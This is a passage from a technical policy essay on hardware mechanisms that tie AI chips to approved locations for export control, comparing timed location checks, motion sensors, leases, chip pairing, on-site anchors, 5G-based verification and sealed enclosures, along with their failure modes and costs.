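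Girish, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Private proofs of when and where*, address this by tying the hidden coordinates to timed messages. Among the possible uses, they mention proving that a GPU is operating in an American data centre. In simplified form, their method works as follows:

1. The device chooses an encryption key and commits to it, so that it cannot change the key later.
2. Verifiers at known positions send out timed challenges for every point where the device might be.
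3. The device can answer correctly and on time only for the point where it really is. For all the other points it sends dummy answers, timed to arrive when a real answer would.
4. The device encrypts every answer, so the verifiers cannot tell the real one from the dummies.
5. The device then proves in zero knowledge that one of the encrypted answers for a point in the permitted region is correct.

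The verifiers learn that the device was in the region at that time, but not where in the region it was. The device can also prove something about its location later, such as that it was not near a certain place at noon the day before.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that everyone knows the time and their own position exactly, and that signals travel at a fixed speed, unlike packets crossing the internet. It also assumes that the verifiers follow the protocol, though they may try to learn more from the messages. The number of possible points is finite, and the work grows with it. Malaysia alone would need about 3,300 points if they were 10 km apart, and more to cover different times.

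Most importantly, Girish and colleagues assume that a secure way to verify a single position already exists. Chandran and colleagues showed that timed messages cannot provide this security against several cheats if the device has no secret. Girish and colleagues therefore rely mainly on quantum messages and on the assumption that the cheats share only limited entanglement. Their privacy layer halves the amount of entanglement that the proof can tolerate. They note that ordinary messages are enough if there is only one cheat, and mention trusted hardware as another way around the problem.

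A zero-knowledge proof would add little for AI chips, because they would use trusted hardware. A regulator that trusts the chip's firmware and key can accept a signed message saying that the chip is in an allowable area, which reveals no more than the proof would. Without that trust, the proof is not convincing either, because the chip supplied the coordinates.

### The price of privacy

Besides protecting privacy, local enforcement acts immediately, because a chip that applies the rule itself stops working without an investigation. Under the reporting system that Avellar and Grunewald outline, the US export-control agency would periodically ask exporters or users to have their chips contact the nearest landmark. Someone would then have to notice a bad result and act on it.

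Like any country rule, a distance rule has to fail closed, meaning that the chip stops working unless the check succeeds. Petrie and colleagues note that a remote "stop" command would not be enough, because the owner could block it. Honest owners therefore depend on landmarks that other people run to keep their chips working.

A chip can immediately try again after a single late reply, but a landmark outage is more serious. A server that is unavailable 0.1% of the time is down for nearly 9 hours a year. If the chip can use either of two such servers, and they fail independently, both are down for only about 32 seconds a year. But a cut in the data centre's own internet line blocks access to every landmark at once, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that attackers could flood the landmarks with traffic. Either problem would stop chips that rely on the landmarks, even if nobody had moved the chips.

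Whoever runs the landmarks could also shut chips down deliberately. Petrie and colleagues suggest anonymous requests, so that an operator cannot single out a chip, but acknowledge that the operator could refuse to answer anonymous requests. An operator could also refuse all requests from a certain network address. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that chips accept landmarks run by several states. This makes a shutdown harder, but if a signature from any one operator is enough, the system is only as secure as the least trustworthy operator.

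They also propose a minimum set of permitted uses that no authority can withdraw, such as work in small clusters or running approved AI models. An outage would then disrupt honest owners less, but a smuggled chip in Shenzhen would keep the same abilities.

Local enforcement and anonymous requests leave the regulator with no record of individual chips. If chips reported their locations, an investigator might notice that 27 servers from one buyer all stopped reporting in the same week. The missing record matters little if smuggled chips really do stop running. But if an owner has found a way to slow their clocks, the chips keep running and nothing shows the regulator that the rule has failed.

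A chip can do some of the detection itself. Rajaraman and colleagues' outside computer flags any chip that fails at least 9 of its last 1,000 checks. When they applied this test to their simulated timings, it flagged all 20 chips relayed over 100 km, after a median of 374 checks, and none of the 20 that were not relayed. A chip could count its own failures in the same way and stay off once the count reached 9. But it could not compare itself with other chips from the same buyer, which is often how investigators find a smuggling network.

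Owners who keep their machines off the internet would gain the least, because chip-side timing removes the need to report a location but still requires outside contact. The *Interim Report* says its protected chips should be able to work even in isolation. That is plausible for a limit on the number of operations, but not for a location rule that depends on landmarks. O'Gara and colleagues list compatibility with isolated data centres as an open question. The connection could be very narrow, since one check needs only a 32-byte nonce and a 64-byte signature, and a gateway could block everything else. But it would still have to lead to a machine outside the owner's control, and the chip would stop if the connection stayed broken for too long.

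## How long does a location check at installation stay true?

A data centre that keeps its machines off the internet might still accept one location check when it installs the chips, after which the chips would contact nobody. But somebody can move a chip the next day, so the check is only useful if its result lapses when the chip is moved.

### What the check leaves in the chip

Suppose that a manufacturer ships 1,000 chips to Kuala Lumpur in a locked state, so that none of them will run yet. The check could then go like this:

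1. An inspector visits the building, or a landmark in Singapore runs a timed exchange with each chip.
2. Each chip signs a nonce with its secret key, and the inspector or landmark records which chip answered.
3. An authority, such as the manufacturer or the export regulator, signs an activation, a short message that names one chip and permits it to run.
4. The chip checks the signature with the authority's public key, confirms that the activation names it, and stores the activation.
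5. At every later start, the chip looks for a valid activation and refuses to run without one.

The inspector also needs to time the chip's response, because a cable in a Kuala Lumpur rack could lead to a relay that forwards the nonce to a chip in Shenzhen. If the signature comes back within a millisecond, the chip is at most 150 km away.

This check stops smugglers from using locked chips diverted on the way from the factory, because those chips never get activated. A smuggler has to install them in an approved country first. If the 27 Earthmade servers had needed activation, somebody would have had to set them up in Malaysia before sending them on.

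But the activation is a string of stored bits that travels with the chip. If the owner flies the chip to Shenzhen, the signature is still valid and still matches the chip. In the earlier notation, the activation is part of *s*, which is the same in both cities. The activation proves only that the chip was in Kuala Lumpur on the day of the check.

Web security has the same problem. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a statement signed by a certification authority. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) discusses an earlier proposal for the authority to check where a server is and tie the certificate to that place. The paper argues that a check at the time of issue doesn't guarantee where the server is when somebody connects to it later. It proposes measuring the location for each connection instead. It also suggests that an authority could revoke a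 location after a data centre moves, much as authorities now revoke certificates.

Revocation works for browsers because their users want to know when a certificate is bad. The owner of a smuggled chip can block a revocation message, so the chip's activation has to expire on its own. Petrie (2025) reaches the same conclusion about his own design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar scheme for international agreements, in which chips are located initially and then continuously monitored by security cameras or by mechanisms in the chips.

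### Machine tools that lock when somebody moves them

One option is a sensor that cancels a chip's activation when the chip moves. Makers of machine tools, the computer-controlled lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts, have sold something similar for more than twenty years. Japan controls exports of their best machines because those can make weapons parts.

According to American Machinist's *Machine Tools as WMDs*, Marubeni Citizen-Cincom fitted relocation detectors to machines bound for Asian countries in 2001 and made them standard on all its new machines in April 2007. Mazak later did the same. American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance* explains that any move trips Mazak's detector, and the machine will not restart until its owner gets a new code from the company.

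The detectors vary in what they sense. A patent application, *Displacement Detector and Machine Having Displacement Detector* (2008), describes a gyroscope fixed to the machine. The machine counts as moved once it has turned through more than a set angle. A sample notice in *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024), a guide from the Japanese makers' association JMTBA, warns that the machine will stop after excessive vibration as well as after a move.

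DMG MORI's *Export Control* describes a stricter procedure. The company says it fits all its machines with a GPS-based detector. Before a machine can start, authorised staff register the coordinates of the site and the name of the employee who will go there. That employee takes a GPS reading at the machine and confirms that it matches the registered coordinates. This reading is trustworthy because the company's own employee takes it. DMG MORI combines this installation check with a motion sensor and repeats the check after every move.

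Japan's licensing rules cover these devices, and a 2010 notice from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry sets out what a detector must do to qualify. The maker must guarantee that the machine will stop working if it is moved off its original floor, even within the same building. The maker keeps the password and may release it only with the exporter's consent, and the exporter must first check that the customer is keeping its promises about how it uses the machine. In return, the customer no longer needs the exporter's consent to move the machine within the country, as long as the owner and user stay the same.

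The arrangement burdens honest firms. In March 2014 the ministry made detectors compulsory for machines sold from dealers' stock in a group of countries, because dealers and customers kept breaking their written promises. In a 2015 letter, CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that works on export controls, asked the ministry to exempt seven of those countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. Its members had said that a detector made small lathes completely uncompetitive on price. Firms without a local service network also had to send someone from Japan, because only certain people may enter the password. JMTBA lists honest reasons for moving a machine, such as a merger, a bankruptcy, a natural disaster or an order from the local government.

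### How well the locks have worked

The ministry apparently still thinks the detectors are worth having. According to its 2025 briefing on export-control changes, machines with detectors became eligible, for some destinations, for a bulk licence that covers many shipments. But the ministry's confidence is weak evidence that the detectors work, and hardly any figures are public.

JMTBA and CISTEC made the industry's case in a 2021 letter to the ministry. They admitted that machine tools account for almost all breaches of end-use promises, but argued that a machine whose detector has tripped cannot cut metal and so poses no security risk. They asked the ministry not to count such cases as breaches. As proof, the exporter would submit photographs of the machine, its locked screen and its serial number. The argument is reasonable for a machine that is still locked, but the letter gives no figures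 for how many detectors had tripped, how many had failed to, or how many owners had bypassed them.

Cases from Russia show what a relocation lock can miss, although they do not test one directly. Japan's ministry found that more than 300 precision machines made by Tsugami had gone missing after being sold to seven Chinese companies, according to Kyiv Independent's *Japan says Russian military obtained banned machine tools via Chinese firms* (2025). Investigators had traced about 30 of them to Russia, and nobody could disable them remotely. Neither this account nor StateWatch's *“Lost” Machines* (2025) mentions whether the machines had relocation detectors, but StateWatch reports that almost all the Tsugami machines Russia imported in 2023 and 2024 were unused. A detector that starts working only after the first installation would not stop unused machines from being diverted and installed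 elsewhere, but DMG MORI's procedure would stop them from running, because the machine does not start until an employee has been to the site.

Many other machines in Russian weapons plants may never have been moved without authorisation. Ukrainian military intelligence identified 1,400 Western machine tools at 160 plants, and 80% of them had probably arrived before the full-scale invasion, according to a separate StateWatch investigation. DMG MORI, which had a factory in Russia, had made more of them than any other company. A relocation lock does not trip if a machine stays where its maker installed it, even after the country has become a forbidden destination. DMG MORI told the Financial Times in 2023 that it was developing a way to track its machines and disable them remotely, according to Agentstvo's *Russian military-industrial complex continued receiving German machine tools*. Unlike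 the company's relocation detectors, this would cover machines that had never moved.

AI chips would have the same weakness if the export rules changed after installation. The activation would still mark the site as approved, and no sensor would detect the rule change.

### Motion sensors in a server

Even a crude motion sensor would detect most journeys. With a threshold of 0.01 m/s², it would miss a trolley that took 100 seconds to reach a slow walking pace. But tilting the server by one degree changes the reading by about 0.17 m/s², and a lorry journey by road would almost certainly tilt it that much. The lorry would also have to turn corners, which a gyroscope would detect.

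A small battery can keep the sensor working while the server is off. A miniature accelerometer that only detects movement can run on about 10 microamperes, so a one-ampere-hour battery would last roughly 11 years, ignoring self-discharge. The owner might drain or freeze the battery. In their *Interim Report*, Petrie and colleagues address this for the sensors that guard their sealed enclosure by having a battery failure permanently disable the chip, as a break-in would. For a location rule, erasing the activation would be enough, and an honest owner with a flat battery could then ask for another check. A tamper sensor that only detects somebody opening the server could not replace the accelerometer, because the owner can move the server without opening it.

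False alarms are a bigger problem for chips than for lathes, which can weigh several tonnes and stay in one spot for years. Petrie and colleagues note that GPUs often fail, and technicians then have to pull out the server. For the first few seconds, moving a server to the repair bench looks much like moving it to the airport. Japan's 2010 standard would allow the move to the repair bench, since it stays on the same floor, but a cheap motion sensor cannot reliably detect when a server leaves the floor. The designer will probably have to let either move cancel the activation.

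If each chip gives one false alarm in ten years, a site with 10,000 chips has 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. If every alarm required a visit like DMG MORI's, an inspector would have to be on site practically every day. If the chip could clear the alarm through a timed exchange with a landmark, the interruption would last a few seconds. Motion sensors therefore suit sites with a network connection much better than the isolated sites where a one-off check is most useful.

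### An activation that disappears with the power

A designer can also omit the battery and store the activation in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Unplugging a chip in Kuala Lumpur to move it to Shenzhen would then lock it.

Petrie's proposed off-switch would consist of thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, in each AI chip. Each block would control a minor but essential task, such as routing data or adding numbers. A block holds an allowance that starts at zero whenever the power comes on. To raise it, the block generates a nonce, the owner passes the nonce to an authorising body, and the body returns a signed licence for that nonce. Every operation the block performs reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops working. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. A block needs fewer than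 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Petrie does not report any tests on a manufactured chip.

The drawback is that every power cut and maintenance restart also locks an honest owner's chips. Whether this matters depends on how the chips are unlocked. If they can reach a landmark, a restart adds little delay, though the authorising body has to handle the load of licence requests. In one rough calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to about 23,000 licences a second. A single site with 10,000 such chips would need 10 million licences after a blackout. Without a network, somebody has to visit the site after each power cut.

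Restarts can also use up a limited supply of licences. Petrie describes a variant without cryptography, in which each licence reveals part of a secret stored in the block. He allows for about 100 licences over five years. Monthly renewal uses 60, which leaves about 40 for restarts.

An owner can try to move the server without switching it off. Data-centre servers usually have more than one power supply, so the owner can move the plugs one at a time from the wall to a battery. A server that draws one kilowatt while idle would need about two kilowatt-hours for the two-hour drive from Gdansk to Kaliningrad, which is roughly what four car batteries hold. A generator on the lorry could power 27 such servers. An airline would probably not accept a running server as freight, so moving one from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen would mean keeping it powered for days at sea or on the road.

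Combining this with a motion sensor works better than using either alone. The chip loses its activation if the owner cuts the power, and if the power stays on, the sensor runs for the whole journey without needing its own battery. To move the chip undetected, the owner would have to interfere with the sensor, which is difficult if it is sealed in the package with the chip.

### Permissions that run out

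A motion sensor can fail and an owner can keep the power on, so a designer might also give the activation an end date. A signed permission that expires is often called a lease. O'Gara and colleagues describe a version called offline licensing, in which a licence sets how much computing the chip may do, a meter in the chip tracks how much it has done, and a mechanism shuts the chip down or slows it when the licence runs out.

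A licence provider signs each licence. The licence names one chip, so the owner cannot use it on another. It also carries a number, and the chip rejects any number lower than the last one it accepted, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence. Petrie's nonces serve the same purpose. Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions in some of its processors, which shows that the basic method works commercially, though Intel's customers have much less reason to attack it.

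The proposals leave open who would sign. O'Gara and colleagues treat that as a policy question. Petrie mentions national regulators or the parties to an international agreement, and suggests requiring several of them to sign together, because anyone who stole a lone signing key could license every chip in the world. Destroying the only copy of the key would be just as serious, since every chip would stop permanently once its allowance ran out, so Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places.

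Renewal does not need a permanent connection, so an isolated data centre could manage it under either of two proposals. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a site has time to repair a broken line, and says that the nonces and licences could go by satellite link or on a hand-carried storage device. Under the scheme in Petrie and colleagues' *Interim Report*, a chip stops working unless it installs a firmware update about every three months.

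But a renewal of this kind does not test where the chip is. The licence provider receives a nonce and returns a signature. If both travel by courier and the exchange takes an hour, the distance bound is

300,000 km/s × 3,600 s ÷ 2 = 540 million km,

or more than three times the distance to the Sun. The provider can refuse a customer whose papers look wrong, but papers are what smugglers falsify.

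Petrie's main design gives the provider even less evidence of location. The blocks hold no secret key that could be stolen, but this also means that a nonce is just a random number that anyone could have sent. An owner with an approved site in Kuala Lumpur could submit nonces from chips in Shenzhen under the site's name. If the provider limited the site to licences for 1,000 chips, the owner could still run 1,000 chips in total, in any city.

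A lease can therefore enforce a country rule only if the provider requires a new location check for each renewal. The chip could sign a timed challenge from a landmark, as chips do in Rajaraman and colleagues' 5G system before they receive short-lived permissions. At an isolated site, an inspector would need to bring the licence and repeat the original check at the rack. O'Gara and colleagues treat location checks and offline licensing as separate mechanisms, and delivering a licence on a memory stick does not by itself check the chip's location.

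### How long a lease should be

Suppose that every renewal does test location. The worst case is an owner who renews on Monday morning and moves the chip on Monday afternoon. If the lease lasts *L* days and the chip has a working life of five years, or 1,825 days, the chip can spend at most

*L* ÷ 1,825

of its life running in the wrong country. A 30-day lease gives 1.6% and a 90-day lease 4.9%. Days in transit come out of this too, so a ten-day journey would reduce the 1.6% to 1.1%. Few smugglers would pay full price for a server that stops after three weeks.

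This limit assumes that the chip never goes back. An owner could instead fly it to Kuala Lumpur for each renewal. If the flight and handling take two days each way, a chip with a 30-day lease can still spend 26 days out of every 30 in Shenzhen, or 87% of its life. That takes about 60 round trips and 120 border crossings in five years. If customs officers caught 2% of crossings, the chance of getting through all of them would be

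0.98^120 ≈ 0.09.

With a 90-day lease there are about 40 crossings, and the chance rises to 45%. A lease that disappears when the power goes off prevents this more cheaply, because the chip would always arrive in Shenzhen locked.

The owner could also collect licences in advance. In Petrie's design each licence adds to the allowance, so an owner who collected twelve 30-day licences in one afternoon could then run the chip in Shenzhen for nearly a year. To prevent this, the chip has to cap its allowance at the amount one licence grants.

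Shorter leases restrict smugglers more, but they give honest sites more chances to miss a renewal. The right-hand column of the table assumes, for illustration, that a site misses one renewal in a thousand and that misses are independent.

| Lease | Greatest share of a five-year life after a move | Renewals in five years | Chance of missing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.05% | 1,825 | 84% |
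| 7 days | 0.4% | 261 | 23% |
| 30 days | 1.6% | 61 | 6% |
| 90 days | 4.9% | 20 | 2% |
| 1 year | 20% | 5 | 0.5% |

The longer chips stand idle after a missed renewal, the more an honest site loses. A one-day stop uses up about 0.05% of the chips' working life, in addition to whatever the site's customers lose. If the site has to wait a month for an inspector, it loses 1.6%, which is as much use as a smuggler gets from a 30-day lease.

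The table makes short leases look worse than they are, because its figures are for a site that waits until the last day to renew. A chip with a 30-day lease can renew every night, so it stops only if renewal fails for about 30 days in a row, and a smuggler still gets no more than 30 days of use. For a site with a working connection, even a one-week lease would outlast most network faults. I expect the choice between 30 and 90 days to matter mainly where people do the checking, because a site needs 61 visits in five years with a 30-day lease and 20 with a 90-day lease.

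Leases also disrupt legitimate moves less than motion sensors do. If a building floods, the owner can move the servers to another approved site and run them there until the lease expires, provided the lease remains valid after a power cut. A motion lock would stop the servers on the first day, probably when the owner had the least time to arrange a check.

### Counting days or counting operations

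A lease that ends on a date needs a trusted clock that keeps running while the chip has no power. A clock that runs 10% slow only stretches a 30-day lease to about 33 days. But if the clock stops when the power is off, a chip that spent a year in a warehouse cannot detect that its lease has expired. Such a chip has to lock itself after every power cut or get the time from a trusted source.

A licence for a fixed amount of use needs no clock. O'Gara and colleagues list things a chip could count, including operations, energy and data sent to memory. They report that Petrie favours clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's circuits. The owner gains little by slowing the chip, because the chip then does less work per day and the total work allowed under the licence stays the same.

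The two kinds of limit differ when chips sit idle. A 30-day allowance of full-speed computing lasts 60 days at an honest site whose chips are busy half the time, so less busy sites renew less often. A smuggler can run the same chip at full speed all the time. The allowance is 1.6% of the computing the chip could do in five years, but 3.3% of what the honest site would have done with it in that time. Unless the allowance is erased when the chip loses power, a smuggler can also store the chip for two years and then use the full allowance.

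The better limit depends on the rule's purpose. If the government wants to limit how much computing reaches a forbidden country, counting operations measures that amount directly. If it wants every chip there to have stopped by a certain date, the chips need a clock. A chip can apply both limits and stop at whichever comes first. The date limit then applies even to a chip kept in storage, and the operation limit still stops a chip whose owner has slowed its clock.

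## Can a chip be tied to one building?

A lease can enforce a country rule only if somebody checks the chip's location again at each renewal, which is difficult at a site with no outside connection. A device in the same building could do most of that checking. The chip would then only have to confirm that it is still beside the device, rather than work out its own location, and it could do so over a short cable. If the chip is within 15 km of the device, and the device is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip is in Malaysia. However, the owner may be able to move the device along with the chip.

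### Pairing a chip with other hardware

In the simplest arrangement, called pairing, a chip runs only when it can find a particular piece of hardware:

1. At the factory or at installation, the chip stores the public key of its partner, such as its circuit board, the rack's controller or another chip.
2. At every start, and regularly afterwards, the chip sends the partner a nonce.
3. The partner signs the nonce with its own secret key.
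4. The chip checks the signature and refuses to run if it is wrong or missing.

Pairing a chip with its circuit board is a poor way to enforce a rule about which country the chip can be in, because the board goes wherever the chip goes. Pairing stops someone from soldering the chip onto another board, but a smuggler can ship the whole server, as prosecutors say happened with Earthmade's 27 servers. A full rack is harder to move, but a freight company can still carry it.

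Chips can also be tied to each other. In Semiconductor Engineering, Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida describes a system in which neighbouring machines keep checking that the others are there, so anyone who wants to take one has to take them all. He says this shows that the machines are together, but not exactly where they are.

Suppose each server is paired with ten others, chosen at random across the site, and runs only if at least eight of them respond. If a thief takes half of the site's servers, only about 5% of the stolen servers will still have enough partners to run. If the owner moves 90% of the servers, about 93% of those moved will still run. Pairing therefore protects an honest owner against the theft of a few servers, but hardly hinders an owner who moves nearly all of them.

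Repairs make pairing hard to maintain. If 5% of servers fail each year and nobody updates the lists, about 16% of the remaining servers will have lost too many partners after three years. Somebody therefore has to approve replacements. If the owner can approve them alone, the owner can also pair the chips with new partners in Shenzhen. If the manufacturer has to sign each change, a dishonest owner can still move half of the servers and report the other half as broken. The manufacturer could demand the broken parts back, but that adds shipping and delay to every honest repair.

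Pairing also needs a time limit on the partner's replies. Without one, the partner can stay in Kuala Lumpur and answer the chip's nonces over the internet after the chip has been moved. The partner's key needs protection too, because a laptop with a copy of it could replace the partner anywhere.

*Technical Options* describes a version of pairing in which a small processor beside each AI chip encrypts the data the chip sends and gives the key only to named partners. A stolen chip then cannot exchange usable data with chips outside its group, which limits it to small jobs. Encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links would use roughly 3% of the chip's computing power. Each sender uses one key for all its partners, so an attacker who breaks into one device could read the data its partners send and imitate them. The chips can still work in any country if the whole group moves together.

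### Two chips with one fingerprint

Engineers at MIT have found a way to pair two chips without storing a key in either. Tidwell (2026), in *MIT Pioneers Two-Chip Authentication to Secure Cryptographic Schemes*, compares it to tearing a sheet of paper in half, since each torn edge is unique but fits the other. The pairing happens while the two chips are still side by side on the same silicon wafer:

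1. The designers place transistors along the shared edge and connect them across it with metal.
2. An LED shines on the wafer, and light-sensitive circuits use its energy to put the transistors under electrical stress.
3. Tiny manufacturing differences decide which transistor breaks down first. The circuit then ensures a complementary result on the other chip.
4. The manufacturer cuts the chips apart, and each keeps its half of the pattern.

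The prototype has 1,024 of these cells on each chip. According to Tidwell, the two halves matched in 98.4% of cells on average, which leaves about 16 mismatches for error correction to fix. Fingerprints from unrelated chips differed in about half of their cells, as random patterns should. The engineers made the prototype with a 65-nanometre process, much coarser than those used for AI chips. The suggested uses are in small devices, such as a sensor in a pill that reports to a receiver on the patient's body.

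An AI chip's package could contain one twin as a small separate chip, with the other twin fixed in the building. No outside server would be needed. But each twin matches only one other, so a site with 10,000 AI chips would need 10,000 twins in its walls. If one twin broke, the other would be useless, because nobody can make a replacement that matches it. An attacker who reads the pattern from one twin also learns the other's. The method improves on a stored key, but the twin in the wall is as easy to move as any other small device, and it can respond over a long-distance connection unless the chip times its responses.

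### An anchor with a time limit

An on-site anchor is a trusted device that somebody other than the owner fixes in an approved building. It works like a landmark at very short range:

1. An inspector bolts the anchor to a wall in Kuala Lumpur and switches on its movement sensor.
2. An authority signs a certificate stating that the anchor's public key belongs to a device in an approved building until a certain date.
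3. Each chip sends the anchor a nonce, and the anchor signs it.
4. The chip checks the certificate and the signature. If the answer came within the time limit, the chip runs until the next check.
5. If somebody moves the anchor, it erases its secret key. It also stops signing when the certificate expires, so the chips do not need their own calendar.

A round trip of one microsecond puts the chip at most 150 metres from the anchor. A one-microsecond limit could tie a chip to one building, but an ordinary signature takes much longer to compute. The designers would need the rapid exchange of single bits that Brands and Chaum proposed, with a dedicated circuit at each end of a direct cable.

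A rule that only checks which country a chip is in can allow a far longer delay. If the reply must arrive within 100 microseconds, the chip is at most 15 km from the anchor, and a fast anchor on the building's own network should be able to sign and reply in that time. This is precise enough even for Gdansk, where a reply from Kaliningrad would take at least 667 microseconds.

The short range also makes the check harder to cheat. An owner who leaves the anchor in Kuala Lumpur and takes the chips to Shenzhen would have to slow the chips' clocks by a factor of about 170, compared with 3.4 for the 5-millisecond landmark check in Singapore. Reply times from chips inside the building vary little, so a relay can add little delay without being detected. An allowance of 50 microseconds would cover the round trip over only 5 km of fibre.

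Moving the sensor from the chips to the anchor also makes repairs much simpler. A site with 10,000 motion sensors might have nearly three false alarms a day, but at the same rate per sensor, a single anchor would have one every ten years. Technicians could carry servers to the repair bench without setting off an alarm, since the bench is well within 15 km. A replacement chip would work as soon as it had checked the anchor's certificate.

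The anchor then becomes a single point of failure. If it breaks once in ten years and takes a week to replace, the site loses about 17 hours a year on average. With two anchors that fail independently, and chips that accept either, the average falls to about two minutes a year. But the owner then has to defeat only one anchor to move the chips.

If chips accept any certified anchor, one stolen anchor key would let chips from every site be used elsewhere, so it may be safer to assign each chip to a few named anchors. That makes legitimate moves between sites slower because somebody has to sign a new assignment.

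If the owner moves the whole installation, detecting it depends entirely on the anchor's movement sensor and seals. Even cutting out the piece of wall behind the anchor would tilt or shake it. Designers can protect one anchor much better than they can protect 10,000 AI chips. The anchor produces little heat, so they can seal it completely and give it a large battery.

The anchor could also check its own latitude with a navigation-grade gyroscope, which is too bulky for a chip's package. The time limit would stop an owner from leaving the gyroscope behind and forwarding its readings. Kuala Lumpur is at about 3 degrees north and Shenzhen at about 22.5, so an anchor moved from Kuala Lumpur and restarted in Shenzhen could detect the change and refuse to sign, without any outside connection. The check would not detect a move between places at nearly the same latitude, such as Seoul and the Chinese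 port of Weihai. It is also only a proposal, and an attacker would look for ways to disturb the gyroscope.

### Timed messages over a power line

Two recent proposals combine timed messages with a circuit that can halt the chip. The earlier one, PowerCATS (Heinrich-Barna, Chen and colleagues, IEEE Access, 2026), sends timed messages to the chip over the power line, according to Rajaraman and colleagues. A protected memory releases the chip's key only after a successful check. If a check fails, the memory overwrites the key, and the chip can no longer decrypt the code it needs to start.

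A power line reaches every chip, but it is a poor channel for precise timing. Its electrical properties change whenever equipment switches on or off, and it picks up bursts of noise. The published PowerCATS timings come from a formula instead of measurements. The formula assumes that messages never wait in a queue and that the error rate stays constant, and the PowerCATS paper lists both as limitations.

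The formula gives a one-way delay of 5.3 to 7.1 milliseconds at zero distance, or 10.6 to 14.2 milliseconds for the round trip. At the speed of light in a vacuum, a reply that takes 14.2 milliseconds could come from up to 2,130 km away. PowerCATS could therefore distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Shenzhen, but not Gdansk from Kaliningrad.

### A phone company's base station as the anchor

5G CATS, by Rajaraman and colleagues, replaces PowerCATS's power line with a radio link. The anchor is a private 5G base station at the data centre, run by a licensed phone company or similar operator. The manufacturer puts a 5G radio, an encryption circuit and the halting circuit inside the AI chip's package, so the messages never pass through the host.

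The verifier sits beside the phone company's core network, has the base station's location, and sends challenges through that station at random times. A chip gets its next lease if it answers correctly and on time, and the phone company's records confirm which cell it answered from.

An ordinary 5G network would not be good enough. Rajaraman and colleagues simulated 20 versions of each type of cell, with 1,000 checks in each. They set the time limit so that an honest chip would fail about one check in a thousand.

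| Simulated result | Ordinary 5G | 5G CATS |
|---|---|---|
| Median round trip | 40.25 ms | 3.92 ms |
| Fastest round trip | 17.11 ms | 3.11 ms |
| Time limit | 56.40 ms | 5.72 ms |
| Longest relay that could fit in the gap | 3,928 km | 260 km |
| Relay at which every reply failed | 2,000 km | 300 km |

The estimates in the fourth row assume that every relayed reply is as quick as the fastest honest one. The ordinary 5G figure depends on two unusually fast replies out of 20,000. The last row comes from simulating the relays directly.

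Ordinary 5G detects relays so poorly because a device has to wait its turn to transmit, and in the simulated cell a turn came only every 10 milliseconds. A reply that was a few milliseconds late often went out in the same turn as one sent without a relay, which hid the delay. A 750 km relay adds 7.5 milliseconds of travel in fibre, but it raised the median round trip by less than 1 millisecond. Even at 1,000 km, the verifier rejected only 0.4% of replies.

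5G CATS uses a low-delay service called URLLC, which some factories use to control machines. In the simulation, URLLC offered a turn to transmit every 1.25 milliseconds. The verifier rejected 1% of replies relayed over 50 km, 27% over 150 km, 99% over 250 km, and all of them at 300 km or more.

The first check would expose a chip in Shenzhen. A relay from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would pass most checks, so the verifier would have to count failures over time. The test for repeated failures caught every chip relayed over 100 km, which would typically take about six hours at one check a minute. At 50 km, it caught 14 of 20 within 1,000 checks.

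The verifier does not have to be near the site. Rajaraman and colleagues tested 5G CATS and PowerCATS against an idealised attacker 3,000 km away, whose replies travel at the speed of light with no other delay. The 5G CATS verifier could be up to 1,410 km from the chip and still distinguish it from the attacker, compared with 291 to 619 km for PowerCATS. The comparison is uneven, because one set of figures comes from a simulation that includes waiting times and the other from a formula that omits them.

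PowerCATS's rule of erasing the key after a failure would be too harsh for either kind of cell, so 5G CATS uses leases instead. In the simulated timings, a permanent lock disabled 9 of 20 honest chips with ordinary 5G and 11 of 20 with the 5G CATS radio. A tighter time limit does not help, because the designers set both limits to reject one honest reply in a thousand.

The figures come from simulations of a very favourable site. Each cell had one chip, 300 metres from the base station with a clear line of sight and no other traffic, while a real cell would serve hundreds or thousands of chips among metal racks. Rajaraman and colleagues did not simulate the comparison with the phone company's records. They tested the leases only by applying the rule to timings they had already produced, and they used the same timings to choose the limit. Their simulator also lacked two URLLC features that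 should make replies faster. They therefore do not claim that a real cell would do better or worse than their figures.

Setting the time limit at a real site is another open problem. An owner who secretly added a relay during calibration would make genuine replies look slow, so the verifier would choose too long a limit. The phone company would have to calibrate the system without letting the owner interfere.

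If the owner moves the chips and the base station to Shenzhen and forwards the traffic to the old connection in Malaysia, messages travel farther to reach the verifier and the replies arrive late. An anchor that the chips time themselves lacks this protection. But 5G CATS relies on constant contact with the verifier to provide it, and a chip stops when the verifier's challenges stop. This makes 5G CATS unsuitable for an isolated site, even though its messages do not use the owner's internet connection.

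Replacing a failed AI chip requires registering a new 5G subscriber and linking the subscription to the new chip's identity. Existing chips cannot join, because the radio has to be inside the chip package.

### Sealing the chips in an enclosure

The sealed enclosure that Petrie and colleagues propose as protection against tampering might also tie chips to a building if it were large enough. Their design, called flexHEG, allows several AI chips to share one enclosure and one guarantee processor. *Technical Options* describes how such an enclosure could react to a break-in:

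1. A fine conductor runs back and forth through the walls, and a circuit keeps measuring its electrical resistance or capacitance.
2. Cutting or drilling through the wall changes the measurement. Other sensors watch for lasers, radiation and sudden changes in temperature or voltage.
3. The enclosure erases the secret keys.
4. If the rule also has to prevent later use, the enclosure destroys part of the chip, for example by sending a surge of voltage through it or by permanently changing thousands of tiny switches.

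A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. Petrie and colleagues keep the break-in detector separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely.

Another design, which does not need a battery, derives the enclosure's key from small irregularities in the conductor, so breaking the wall changes the conductor and destroys the key. But deriving the key can take seconds, and *Technical Options* warns that some attacks may be faster. Losing the key disables the chip only if the chip needs it to decrypt something essential, such as its firmware. A single leaked copy of that firmware could make every opened chip usable again.

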